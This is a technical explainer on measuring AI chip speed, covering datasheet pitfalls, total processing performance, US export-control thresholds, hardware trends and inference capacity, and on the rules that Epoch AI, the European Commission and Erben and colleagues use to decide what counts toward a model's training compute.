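The easiest mistake to make is probably using a sparse speed. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip some multiplications by zero if two in every group of four neighbouring parameters are zero. This halves the computing time, so NVIDIA quotes an "effective" speed twice as high, counting the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Parameters don't follow this pattern unless a developer forces them to, which ordinary training doesn't do. The dense speed, which excludes this doubling, is therefore the one to use.

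The A100's datasheet lists the dense and sparse speeds side by side, with an asterisk on the sparse one. The H100's datasheet gives only the sparse speed for each tensor format, with a footnote marking it as sparse. Its BF16 row reads 1,979 TFLOPS, which the reader has to halve to get the dense speed of about 990. The H100's dense INT8 speed is also 1,979, and the A100's sparse TF32 and dense BF16 speeds are both 312, so finding the expected number somewhere on a datasheet is a weak check.

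Mistaking the ordinary-core speed for the tensor-core speed causes larger errors and makes estimates too low. The A100's two BF16 speeds differ by a factor of eight. Many datasheets for data-centre chips leave out the slower 16-bit rows, but NVIDIA's fuller table for the A100 includes them. If a source gives only one FP16 speed, comparing it with the FP32 speed usually shows which type of core it refers to. For the A100, an FP16-to-FP32 ratio of 4 means ordinary cores and a ratio of 16 means tensor cores.

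Entering the A100's INT8 speed as FLOP/s doubles the compute estimate. The datasheet lists INT8 speed in TOPS instead of TFLOPS, which should reveal the mistake, but people tend to drop the unit when they copy the number into a spreadsheet. The INT8 speed is also the wrong one to use because nobody was training large models in INT8 on A100s.

Some specifications also describe a board or a server instead of a chip. The HGX A100 is a server board with four, eight or sixteen A100s. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2020) lists the eight-chip version at 5 petaFLOP/s in FP16, which is 16 times the dense speed of one A100. The eight chips account for a factor of eight and sparsity for a factor of two, so dividing by eight still gives twice the dense speed of one chip. The FP64 figure in the same row is dense, so no single correction works for the whole row.

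Epoch AI also seems to have mistaken a board for a chip. Its 2023 article lists the K80 as the accelerator with the largest die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, at 1,122 mm². But the article also gives 858 mm² as the largest die that current manufacturing equipment can produce, so the K80 figure is almost certainly the combined area of the card's two GPUs. Papers that mention K80s need similar care. Amazon counted each card's two GPUs separately when it rented them out, so "eight K80s" in a paper may mean four cards, and using the speed of a whole card for each would then double the estimate.

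Two quick checks catch most of these errors. On the A100, dense speed doubles from TF32 to BF16 and again from BF16 to INT8, so a table with a different pattern may mix dense and sparse figures. (Other chips can have other ratios, especially if their makers gave one format extra circuits.) The other check is to calculate the speed from the hardware. Each of the A100's 432 tensor cores performs 256 multiply-adds per clock tick in BF16:

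432 × 256 × 2 × 1.41 × 10⁹ per second ≈ 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

This confirms that 312 TFLOPS is the dense speed of one chip.

### ML OP/s and total processing performance

With so many speeds per chip, it's tempting to use a single summary number. Epoch AI's records contain two.

"ML OP/s" is the chip's highest speed in any format of 8 bits or more, whether floating-point or integer. For the A100 it is 6.2 × 10¹⁴, which is the INT8 speed. An estimate that used this figure as the peak for a BF16 training run would be double the correct value. ML OP/s measures only how fast the chip could run some machine-learning task in its most favourable format.

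ML OP/s can also distort comparisons between chips. NVIDIA gives the V100 a tensor speed of 125 TFLOPS in FP16, its fastest format of 8 bits or more. The A100 is therefore five times as fast as the V100 by ML OP/s, but only 2.5 times as fast when both chips use FP16. The change of format doubles the apparent speedup. The measure also doesn't account for whether a chip can train models. Google's first TPU reaches 92 TOPS in INT8, so it ranks far above the K80, which reaches under 9 TFLOPS in FP32, even though only the K80 can train a model on its own.

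Total processing performance (TPP) corrects for format by multiplying each speed by the number of bits in the format. A chip's TPP is the highest result. For the A100 in INT8:

6.2 × 10¹⁴ OP/s × 8 bits ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁵ bit-OP/s

Several of the A100's formats give the same result:

- FP16 or BF16: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- INT8: 624 × 8 = 4,992
- INT4: 1,248 × 4 = 4,992

These products are in units of 10¹² bit-operations per second, the scale US regulators use. Epoch AI writes out the full number. Filling in the blank INT4 field in the A100's record would change neither TPP nor ML OP/s. FP32 on the ordinary cores gives only 624, and FP64 on the tensor cores gives 1,248, so a chip built mainly for scientific simulation scores low for its size.

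TPP is a better measure than ML OP/s for comparing chips from different generations, because a maker can't raise it simply by halving the length of the numbers and doubling the speed. Neither measure is a training speed. An analyst can get one by dividing TPP by the bit length of the format used in training, but only if the chip reaches its highest TPP in that format.

### The US export-control test

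US export rules classify chips by TPP. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, lists advanced chips under entry 3A090. The October 2023 rule (Federal Register, 2023) replaced the original four-part criteria with the simpler paragraphs that still apply. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of the entry.

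The latest revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It changes which countries and data centres need a licence, but Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the technical parameters stay the same. The thresholds in late 2026 are therefore:

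| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. This measure prevents a maker from avoiding the rule by selling the same technology in smaller pieces. A board's figures can mislead here too, because dividing one chip's TPP by the area of two dies would halve the density.

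Under a note to the entry, none of these paragraphs applies to a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is covered whatever its purpose, although one that isn't for data centres may qualify for an exception from the usual licence.

The definition of TPP resolves most of the ambiguities in datasheets. It uses the highest speed the maker claims, counts a multiply-add as two operations, and takes the dense figure for chips that offer both dense and sparse processing. If number formats give different results, the highest result counts. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, which is 4% above the main threshold. Its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 mm² ≈ 6.0, so it also meets the criteria in the second paragraph.

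The RTX 4090 is a harder case because it is a gaming card. NVIDIA's white paper on Ada, the card's architecture, gives a dense INT8 speed of 660.6 TOPS:

660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285

The RTX 4090's total processing performance (TPP) is 10% above 4,800, so the card meets the numerical threshold for control under both the 2023 rule and the current one. Being a gaming card doesn't exempt it. NVIDIA later sold a version in China called the RTX 4090 D, with 456 tensor cores instead of 512. At the same clock speed, its TPP is about 4,707. The entry doesn't cover this version because its TPP is below 4,800 and it isn't for data centres.

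The RTX 4090 has a slightly higher TPP (5,285) than the A100 but is much slower for training. Its FP16 speed of 330 TFLOPS, which gives that TPP, applies only when the chip also keeps its running totals in FP16. Training normally keeps them in FP32 to limit rounding errors, and in that mode the card reaches about 165 TFLOPS, roughly half the A100's speed. The legal test uses the highest TPP in any mode, so it does not reflect this difference.

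Passing the test is good evidence that a chip would be useful for machine learning, but failing it is little evidence that it wouldn't be. The V100 has a TPP of 125 × 16 = 2,000 and a die of 815 mm², which gives a density of about 2.5, so it meets the criteria in none of the four paragraphs. Yet it was NVIDIA's main training chip for about three years. The rule was meant to restrict powerful chips, whereas a catalogue of machine-learning hardware has to include weaker ones too.

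Chip factories sometimes have to classify a chip whose datasheet they can't rely on. For chips made with advanced processes, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells factories and packaging companies to presume that the product falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. One way to overcome this presumption is for the factory, or an approved packaging company, to attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors; the A100 has about 54 billion. Transistor count is a crude proxy for speed, but a factory can estimate the count from the die size and manufacturing process without knowing the chip's number formats. The November 2026 rule leaves designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

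Other parts of the rules set much higher TPP thresholds. Since January 2026, officials have considered some licence applications for exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. For this review, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a chip to have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bureau gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, about 1,980 TOPS in INT8, so its TPP is about 15,800. Using the sparse speed would give about 31,700 and make the H200 appear to be over the limit. Exporters also can't rely on the datasheet alone, because an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips are exported.

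The November 2026 rule applies the measure to whole data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s. An operator who mistakenly added up sparse speeds would think it had reached the limit with about 380 H100s.

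## How the choice of chips and formats changes the hardware trend

Published doubling times for the speed of AI chips range from 0.8 to 2.3 years. Most of the spread comes from which chips analysts included and which of each chip's speeds they plotted.

### Two sets of chips in 2023

In a November 2023 study for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos compared two sets of chips. The machine-learning set contained 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that developers commonly used in notable experiments. The general set contained 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, most of which were rarely used to train models. The researchers took peak speeds from the manufacturers' specifications and fitted an exponential trend to each set.

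FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years in both sets, but the machine-learning chips were consistently among the fastest available. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested that this was because researchers tend to pick the most powerful hardware they can get, and because makers had begun to design high-end data-centre chips specifically for them.

The machine-learning set contains only chips that people chose for machine learning, so it is a sample from the top of each year's range. This selection raises the trend line, but it makes the line steeper only if the best chips improve faster than the rest, and in FP32 they didn't. A forecaster could therefore take the FP32 growth rate from either set, but would need the starting speed from the set that represents the chips being forecast.

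The choice of chips may matter more for memory. Memory capacity doubled every 4 years among machine-learning chips and every 3.04 years among general GPUs, or growth of 5.7× and 9.8× per decade. Machine-learning chips may have started with more memory and general GPUs partly caught up. But the estimate for machine-learning chips has an uncertainty range of 3 to 6 years, and the two sets cover different periods, so the difference could also be noise. The gap is smaller for memory bandwidth, which doubled about every 4 years among machine-learning chips and every 3.64 years among general GPUs.

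### Gains from a change of format

FP32 speed follows a regular trend, but it increasingly fails to reflect what developers use. NVIDIA's L40 had the highest FP32 speed of any 2023 machine-learning chip, at about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The H100, NVIDIA's flagship for training, reached only about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Epoch AI measured how much faster each chip ran in other formats than in FP32:

| Format | Average gain over FP32 | Gain on the H100 |
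|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5× | 7× |
| FP16, tensor cores | 8× | 15× |
| INT8 | 13× | 30× |

The averages are rough, since only seven to ten chips had a listed speed in each of these formats. (For FP16, the study's own summary gives 10× instead of 8×.) Most of the gain came from the tensor cores themselves rather than from shorter numbers. On the A100, moving from FP32 on ordinary cores to TF32 on tensor cores multiplies the speed by eight, and switching from TF32 to BF16 doubles it again.

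At the usual pace of FP32 progress, an 8× gain would take about seven years. Chip makers delivered it within a generation or two by adding tensor cores, a step they can take only once. A trend line fitted to each year's best format mixes this one-time gain with regular progress. Suppose chips double in speed every 2.3 years for a decade, and one such gain adds a further 8×. Regular progress gives 20×, and the total is 163×. A straight line from the first year to the last on a logarithmic graph then has a doubling time of 1.4 years. Extending that line for five more years gives growth of 13×, while chips without another one-time gain would improve by 4.5×.

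Huang's law is an extreme case. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examine the version that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented in 2024, in which AI speed grows 1,000-fold in eight years. The series runs from the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOPS in FP16, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 TFLOPS in FP4 with sparsity, which is a doubling every 0.8 years. They object that the series mixes formats, and that number formats can't keep getting shorter.

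Dividing the total into its parts shows how little of it was regular progress:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Sparsity, which counts skipped multiplications | 2× |
| FP16 to FP4, at a doubling for each halving of length | 4× |
| P100 to V100, the first chip with tensor cores | 6.6× |
| One piece of silicon to two in the B200 | 2× |
| Everything else | 10× |

The last row covers the seven years from the V100 to the B200 and is equivalent to a doubling every 2.1 years, close to the FP32 trend. The split is approximate, but chipmakers can't repeat any of the changes in the first four rows indefinitely.

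Format can also reverse a ranking. In 2023, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most FP32 computation per dollar in Epoch AI's data. In INT4, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon. Neither result helps much in choosing a card for training, because the FP32 figure leaves out the RTX 4090's tensor cores and INT4 is a format for inference. In ordinary 16-bit training, the RTX 4090 reaches about an eighth of its INT4 speed, so its advantage there is probably much smaller.

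### Why NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs seem to improve faster

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, because these are the chips most AI developers use. Across 102 of these GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, they found that dense FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 speed every 1.67 years.

The study's FP16 series changes definition twice. NVIDIA's chips had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the series uses their FP32 speeds for those years. In 2016 it switches to FP16 speeds on ordinary cores, and from 2017 it uses tensor-core speeds for chips that have tensor cores. The FP32 series changes similarly in 2020, when tensor cores began to support TF32, which the study counts as FP32.

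Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth rates of 62% a year for FP16 and 51% for FP32, compared with 36% and 28% in Epoch AI's studies of 2023 and 2024. They attribute the difference to Epoch AI's data, which covers about 170 varied devices and so gives rarely used chips a lot of weight, and to Epoch AI's choice to keep ordinary and tensor speeds in separate trends.

A rough calculation suggests that the second reason matters far more. Suppose speed follows a steady trend apart from one jump, and chip releases fall evenly across the period. The jump then raises the slope of the fitted line by

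6 × p × (1 − p) × h ÷ L doublings per year

where L is the length of the series in years, p is how far through it the jump occurs (from 0 to 1), and h is the size of the jump in doublings. Here L is 18 years. For FP16, Epoch AI's average gain of 8× is three doublings, and 2017 is 10/18 of the way through, so the jump adds 0.25 doublings per year. A 2.3-year doubling time is 0.43 doublings per year. The sum is 0.68, or a doubling every 1.47 years, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 1.43. For FP32, a 5× jump in 2020 gives 1.69 years, and they found 1.67.

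Matches this close are partly luck, because releases weren't evenly spaced and the 2.3-year trend comes from a different set of chips. Still, the arrival of tensor cores is easily large enough to explain most of the gap between the two studies. Within NVIDIA's range, the choice of chips matters less. When Del Sozzo and colleagues kept only the fastest GPU of each year, the FP16 doubling time fell only from 1.43 to 1.32 years.

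They defend combining the two kinds of core on the grounds that both compete for space on the same chip. NVIDIA, for example, removed most of the FP64 circuits from the B300 to make room for tensor cores. This is a good reason to combine them when describing how much faster NVIDIA's products became. For forecasting, combining them has a much milder form of the weakness they identify in Huang's law. They say they don't assume formats will keep getting shorter, but anyone who extends their FP16 line assumes another gain on the scale of the one from the first tensor cores.

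One way to avoid this is to start the series after the switch. From the V100's 125 TFLOPS in 2017 to the B200's 2,500 in 2024, dense FP16 speed doubled every 1.6 years. The B300 of 2025 is no faster in FP16, at about 2,250 TFLOPS, and ending the series there gives a doubling time of 1.9 years. Each estimate uses only two chips, which is a weak basis for a trend, but both lie between the two studies' figures.

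### What the difference amounts to in five years

A doubling time of T years means growth by a factor of 2^(5/T) over five years:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, machine-learning chips (Epoch AI) | 4 years | 2.4× |
| Memory bandwidth, NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 3.4 years | 2.8× |
| FP32, machine-learning chips (Epoch AI) | 2.3 years | 4.5× |
| FP32 or TF32, NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 1.67 years | 8× |
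| Dense FP16, NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 1.43 years | 11× |
| Huang's law | 0.8 years | 76× |

If developers owned a fixed number of chips, their computing power would grow 4.5-fold in five years according to one study's trend and 11-fold according to the other's. Over ten years, it would grow 20-fold or 127-fold.

Faster chips also cost more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of NVIDIA's fastest GPU rose by about 23% a year from 2007 to 2025. FP16 speed per dollar still grew 41% a year, or 5.5× in five years, across all the data-centre GPUs with a known price. They found no reliable price for about a third of the chips because large buyers negotiate privately.

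These trends give every chip design equal weight, regardless of how many chips were sold. Epoch AI has since weighted chips by how much buyers spent on them. It divided the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips sold each quarter by their total price, and found that this ratio grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. TPP corrects for number format, so shorter formats alone don't inflate this trend.

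Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, NVIDIA's 2024 generation. A trend fitted to three years of data with one such change depends heavily on its start and end dates. Prices also aren't comparable across makers, because Epoch AI uses the price that customers pay for NVIDIA's chips but the manufacturing partners' price for Google's and Amazon's. This partly explains why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times the H100's performance per dollar.

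### Inference capacity

Even when measured in the right format, a chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many people it can serve, because memory is often the tighter limit. When a language model works as an agent on a long task, its context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The chip caches intermediate results for all of them to avoid recalculating them, and reads from this cache as it produces each new token.

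*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI calculates the index for a fixed workload. Each request in that workload has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to a Russian news report, iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI models how many such requests a chip can serve at once, given its speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, links to other chips and support for short formats. It expresses the result relative to NVIDIA's GB300.

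The index greatly changes comparisons between chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times its inference capacity. Memory can have a large effect because the model's parameters take up a fixed amount of it and only the rest can hold caches. If the parameters fill 60 GB on each chip, an H100 with 80 GB has 20 GB left, while a B300, which uses the same generation of silicon as the GB300, has 210 GB left out of 270 GB. The B300 has 3.4 times the memory but room for more than ten times as many cached requests.

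A GPU's capacity also depends on how many chips it is linked to. In Epoch AI's model, a GPU in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of one with the same silicon in a group of eight, probably in part because a larger group can spread one copy of the parameters over more chips. The GB300's lead over the H100 also comes partly from format, since the H100 has no FP4 circuits.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to the AI chips sold so far. Total capacity for agents grew 4.6× (90% interval 4.2× to 5.1×) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither is comparable to a doubling time for chip speed. Dividing the first by the second removes most of this effect and shows that capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power rose about 1.8×.

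Much of that gain came from another one-time switch, from one chip generation to the next. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the inference capacity but only half of the 8-bit speed. On the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, the last major chip of the previous generation, but NVIDIA's next chip, the VR200, has only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. Epoch AI itself expects growth to slow. The data don't support a forecast of 4.6× annual growth for five years, which would compound to a factor of about 2,000.

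### Modelled capacity and measured throughput

The index doesn't account for software quality or how efficiently a particular model runs. iXBT reports that when Epoch AI compared its prediction with real performance on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The shortfall probably varies between chips, because software for NVIDIA's chips is more mature than software for most rivals, and this variation would distort comparisons. One test on one chip can't show how large the variation is.

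Software matters a lot for agents. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that a system has to send each request to the chips that already hold its cache, and move caches to slower memory when the fast memory is full. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius tested this on a server with eight B300s. Adding a shared storage tier for caches raised output per GPU-hour by 3.7×, according to Nexithon Technologies. Both tests used the same chips, so the index scores would be the same.

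Measured throughput is also imperfect, because it depends on how heavily the operator loads the system. In November 2026 the benchmarking group MLCommons published results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. The system produced about 49,000 tokens per second, or 32 per user, with 1,536 simultaneous requests, and 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user, with five. Artificial Analysis accounts for this by setting minimum response speeds. Its AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays real coding sessions and finds the largest number of agents per megawatt that a system can run while meeting those speeds. This is better evidence than the index for choosing between tested systems, but the index is better for historical trends and unreleased chips because it needs only specifications.

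### Choosing a trend for a forecast

The chips in the trend should be the ones that the people in the forecast will use, and the measure should be whatever limits the task:

| Question | Chips | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will chips be in the largest training runs? | Flagship data-centre chips | Dense speed in the training format, since 2017 |
| How much computing will a given budget buy? | All AI chips sold, weighted by spending | TPP per dollar |
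| What could someone train on a desktop? | Gaming cards | 16-bit training speed and memory capacity |
| How many agents could the world's chips run? | All AI chips in use, weighted by number | Inference capacity, checked against measured throughput |

A hardware trend should use the same number format from start to end. If developers seem likely to change format, the forecast should include the gain as a separate step with its own date and probability. For training speed, the most obvious change would be from 16-bit formats to FP4. On the B300, that would multiply peak speed by about six, from 2,250 to 14,000 TFLOPS, but only for the parts of a training run that can tolerate such low precision. A forecaster can count that gain only once, and there is little room for another because FP4 already uses just four bits.

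## Deciding what belongs in a model's training compute

Before adding up a model's training compute, an analyst has to decide which computations to include. A company may pretrain a model on text, fine-tune it, train it further by reinforcement learning, generate some of the data with another model, and abandon several attempts. Two careful estimates for the same model can differ severalfold because one includes a stage that the other leaves out.

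What counts as training compute depends on the estimate's purpose. Epoch AI wants to compare models over time, so its older guide counts the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. Its current documentation includes pretraining compute and the compute of any pretrained base model used as a component in the main figure, and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) serve a legal purpose. They explain how companies should count compute for two thresholds:

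- **10²³ FLOP.** Above this, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must then document the model and have a copyright policy, among other duties. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.
- **10²⁵ FLOP.** Above this, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

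The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can impose fines.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a third set of rules in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They treat compute as a proxy for capability, one that regulators can check before a model's release, so they try to count whatever compute makes that model more capable. They also recommend raising the higher threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10²⁵ would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

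| Part of development | Epoch AI | European Commission, 10²⁵ test | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reused base model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Separate column | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: training on the model's attempts | Separate column, if it starts from a pretrained model | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: generating the attempts | No explicit rule | Yes, including discarded ones | Yes |
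| Generating reusable synthetic data | No explicit rule | Yes, unless the data is public | No |
| Distillation: running the larger model | No explicit rule | Yes, unless the outputs are public | Yes for token probabilities, no for reusable text |
| Distillation: training the larger model | No explicit rule | No | No |
| Failed runs and experiments | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are interpretations. In its annex, the Commission doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, for example, but it tells providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For the 10²³ test, it uses a narrower definition, covering only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore seems to count towards the higher threshold but not the lower one.

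### Base models and fine-tuning

For years, including fine-tuning made little difference to a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learned to imitate example answers, took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundred times as much.

Including the compute used to train a reused base model makes a much larger difference. If it is left out, a model that a small company adapted in a week would seem to have gained its abilities from almost no compute. However, adding up the totals for several models can then overcount compute. If a company releases a base model and five fine-tuned versions, the sum of the six totals includes the same pretraining run six times. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) avoids this by counting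 each base model once.

The rules give different totals when a developer builds one model out of several. Suppose a company trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combines them into a mixture of experts. Under the Commission's rule, the total is at least 10²⁶ FLOP, because the compute used to train all the combined parameters counts. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest component, 10²⁵ FLOP. They argue that such a combination mostly reuses abilities the parts already had, though they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission's rule is harder to exploit but probably overstates the combined model's capabilities.

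Epoch AI counts training as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way, or if it clearly uses a pretrained model in a distinct phase of training. By that definition, reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model is fine-tuning. Epoch AI's wording doesn't make clear whether the "total" in the main column already includes the fine-tuning column, so users should check a few records before adding the two.

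For the Commission, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model, even after release. A provider could pretrain a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later spend 3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. The total would then be 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it would cross the threshold. (Separate rules apply when one company modifies another's model.)

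### Inclusion by default

Regulators can't list training techniques that nobody has invented yet. Erben and colleagues therefore propose an "inclusionary-by-default" principle, under which a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to exempt it. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

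A computation counts if and only if at least one answer is yes. This makes the principle narrower than its name suggests. It excludes data preparation, reusable synthetic data, abandoned branches of development and most training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score another model's answers.

Erben and colleagues' main example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through many possible continuations, using its neural network to judge them. The network was then trained on the resulting games. They estimate that generating a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹. The ratio of these figures is 540, though they describe the gap as two orders of magnitude. Counting only the parameter updates would leave out 99.8% of the compute.

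AlphaGo Zero's self-play counts under the second question, because each game depended on the network's state at the time and was part of the loop that improved it. This holds whether or not anyone could reuse the games. Erben and colleagues add that the positions would lose much of their value for training a different model. The case for inclusion is stronger without this argument, which is less convincing because earlier Go programs learned from human games, so another network could presumably have learned from AlphaGo Zero's.

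The same test can count one part of a technique and exclude another. To train its Tülu 405B model on human preferences, the research institute AllenAI collected pairs of better and worse answers, then compared the probabilities that two versions of the model assigned to them. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce the answers, because the answers are reusable, but count the compute used to calculate the probabilities, which are useful only for this model. Wherever an analyst draws the boundary, compute is a poor proxy for the effect of such a stage. With 150 million tokens, this part of the training took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 0.001% of the model's total, yet the average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

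To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. This exemption could cover the entire reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025.

### A worked example for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a set of problems, software or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Each round therefore includes both generating attempts and training on them.

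Take a model with 10¹¹ active parameters that generates 10¹² tokens. Generating a token costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on one costs about 6, for reasons that the next section explains. If the developer trains on half of the tokens:

Generation: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

Training: 6 × 10¹¹ × (0.5 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²³ FLOP

The total is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and leaving out generation removes 40% of it.

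The share depends on how much of the output the developer uses. Attempts at a problem that the model always or never solves reveal little about which behaviour is better, so a developer may discard them. If f is the fraction of tokens used for training, generation makes up 1 ÷ (1 + 3f) of the total:

| Share of tokens used for training | Generation as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
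| 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 1% | 97% |

This assumes the model trains once on each token it keeps. Training on the same attempts more than once would lower generation's share of the compute. Scoring them with a large reward model would add compute that the formula leaves out.

Published estimates don't always include the compute used for generation. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for 2 trillion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so this works out at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, which covers both generation and training. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the same article uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which leaves out generation, and gets 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Adding generation would raise that to about 5 × 10¹⁹, an unimportant difference for such a small stage.

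### Synthetic data and distillation

The Commission disagrees most clearly with Erben and colleagues about synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this data unless the data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the best 10.

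Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. They point out that a developer can store the data and use it for other models, much like text written by people. Counting this compute would also treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys the same data. Some datasets also contain answers from many closed models whose compute nobody outside the companies knows. They acknowledge that their recommendation conflicts with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

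The Commission's rule follows the Act more closely, and a provider that generates its own data can apply it easily. But publishing a synthetic dataset would remove the compute used to generate it from the total, even though the model trained on it would be just as capable. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

Distillation trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train the teacher. Counting it could give a small model a total of 10²⁶ FLOP even if its abilities were nowhere near the teacher's. Leaving it out, however, makes the student look surprisingly capable for its compute. Erben and colleagues do count the compute used to run the teacher when it supplies probabilities for each token instead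 of finished text. This is hard to reconcile with their own test, because a fixed teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student's current state.

Epoch AI has no published rule on whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question but leaves it open.

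### Failed runs and experiments

All three sets of rules exclude failed runs and exploratory experiments. The Commission excludes them because they improve the final model only through what people learn from them. Counting them would also make the total depend on a developer's luck and experience, so two companies could report very different numbers for identical models because one needed more attempts to find a good design.

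Counting only final training runs can exclude most of a developer's spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for only 9.6% of such spending at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclose this spending. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12% if that model's family is left out.

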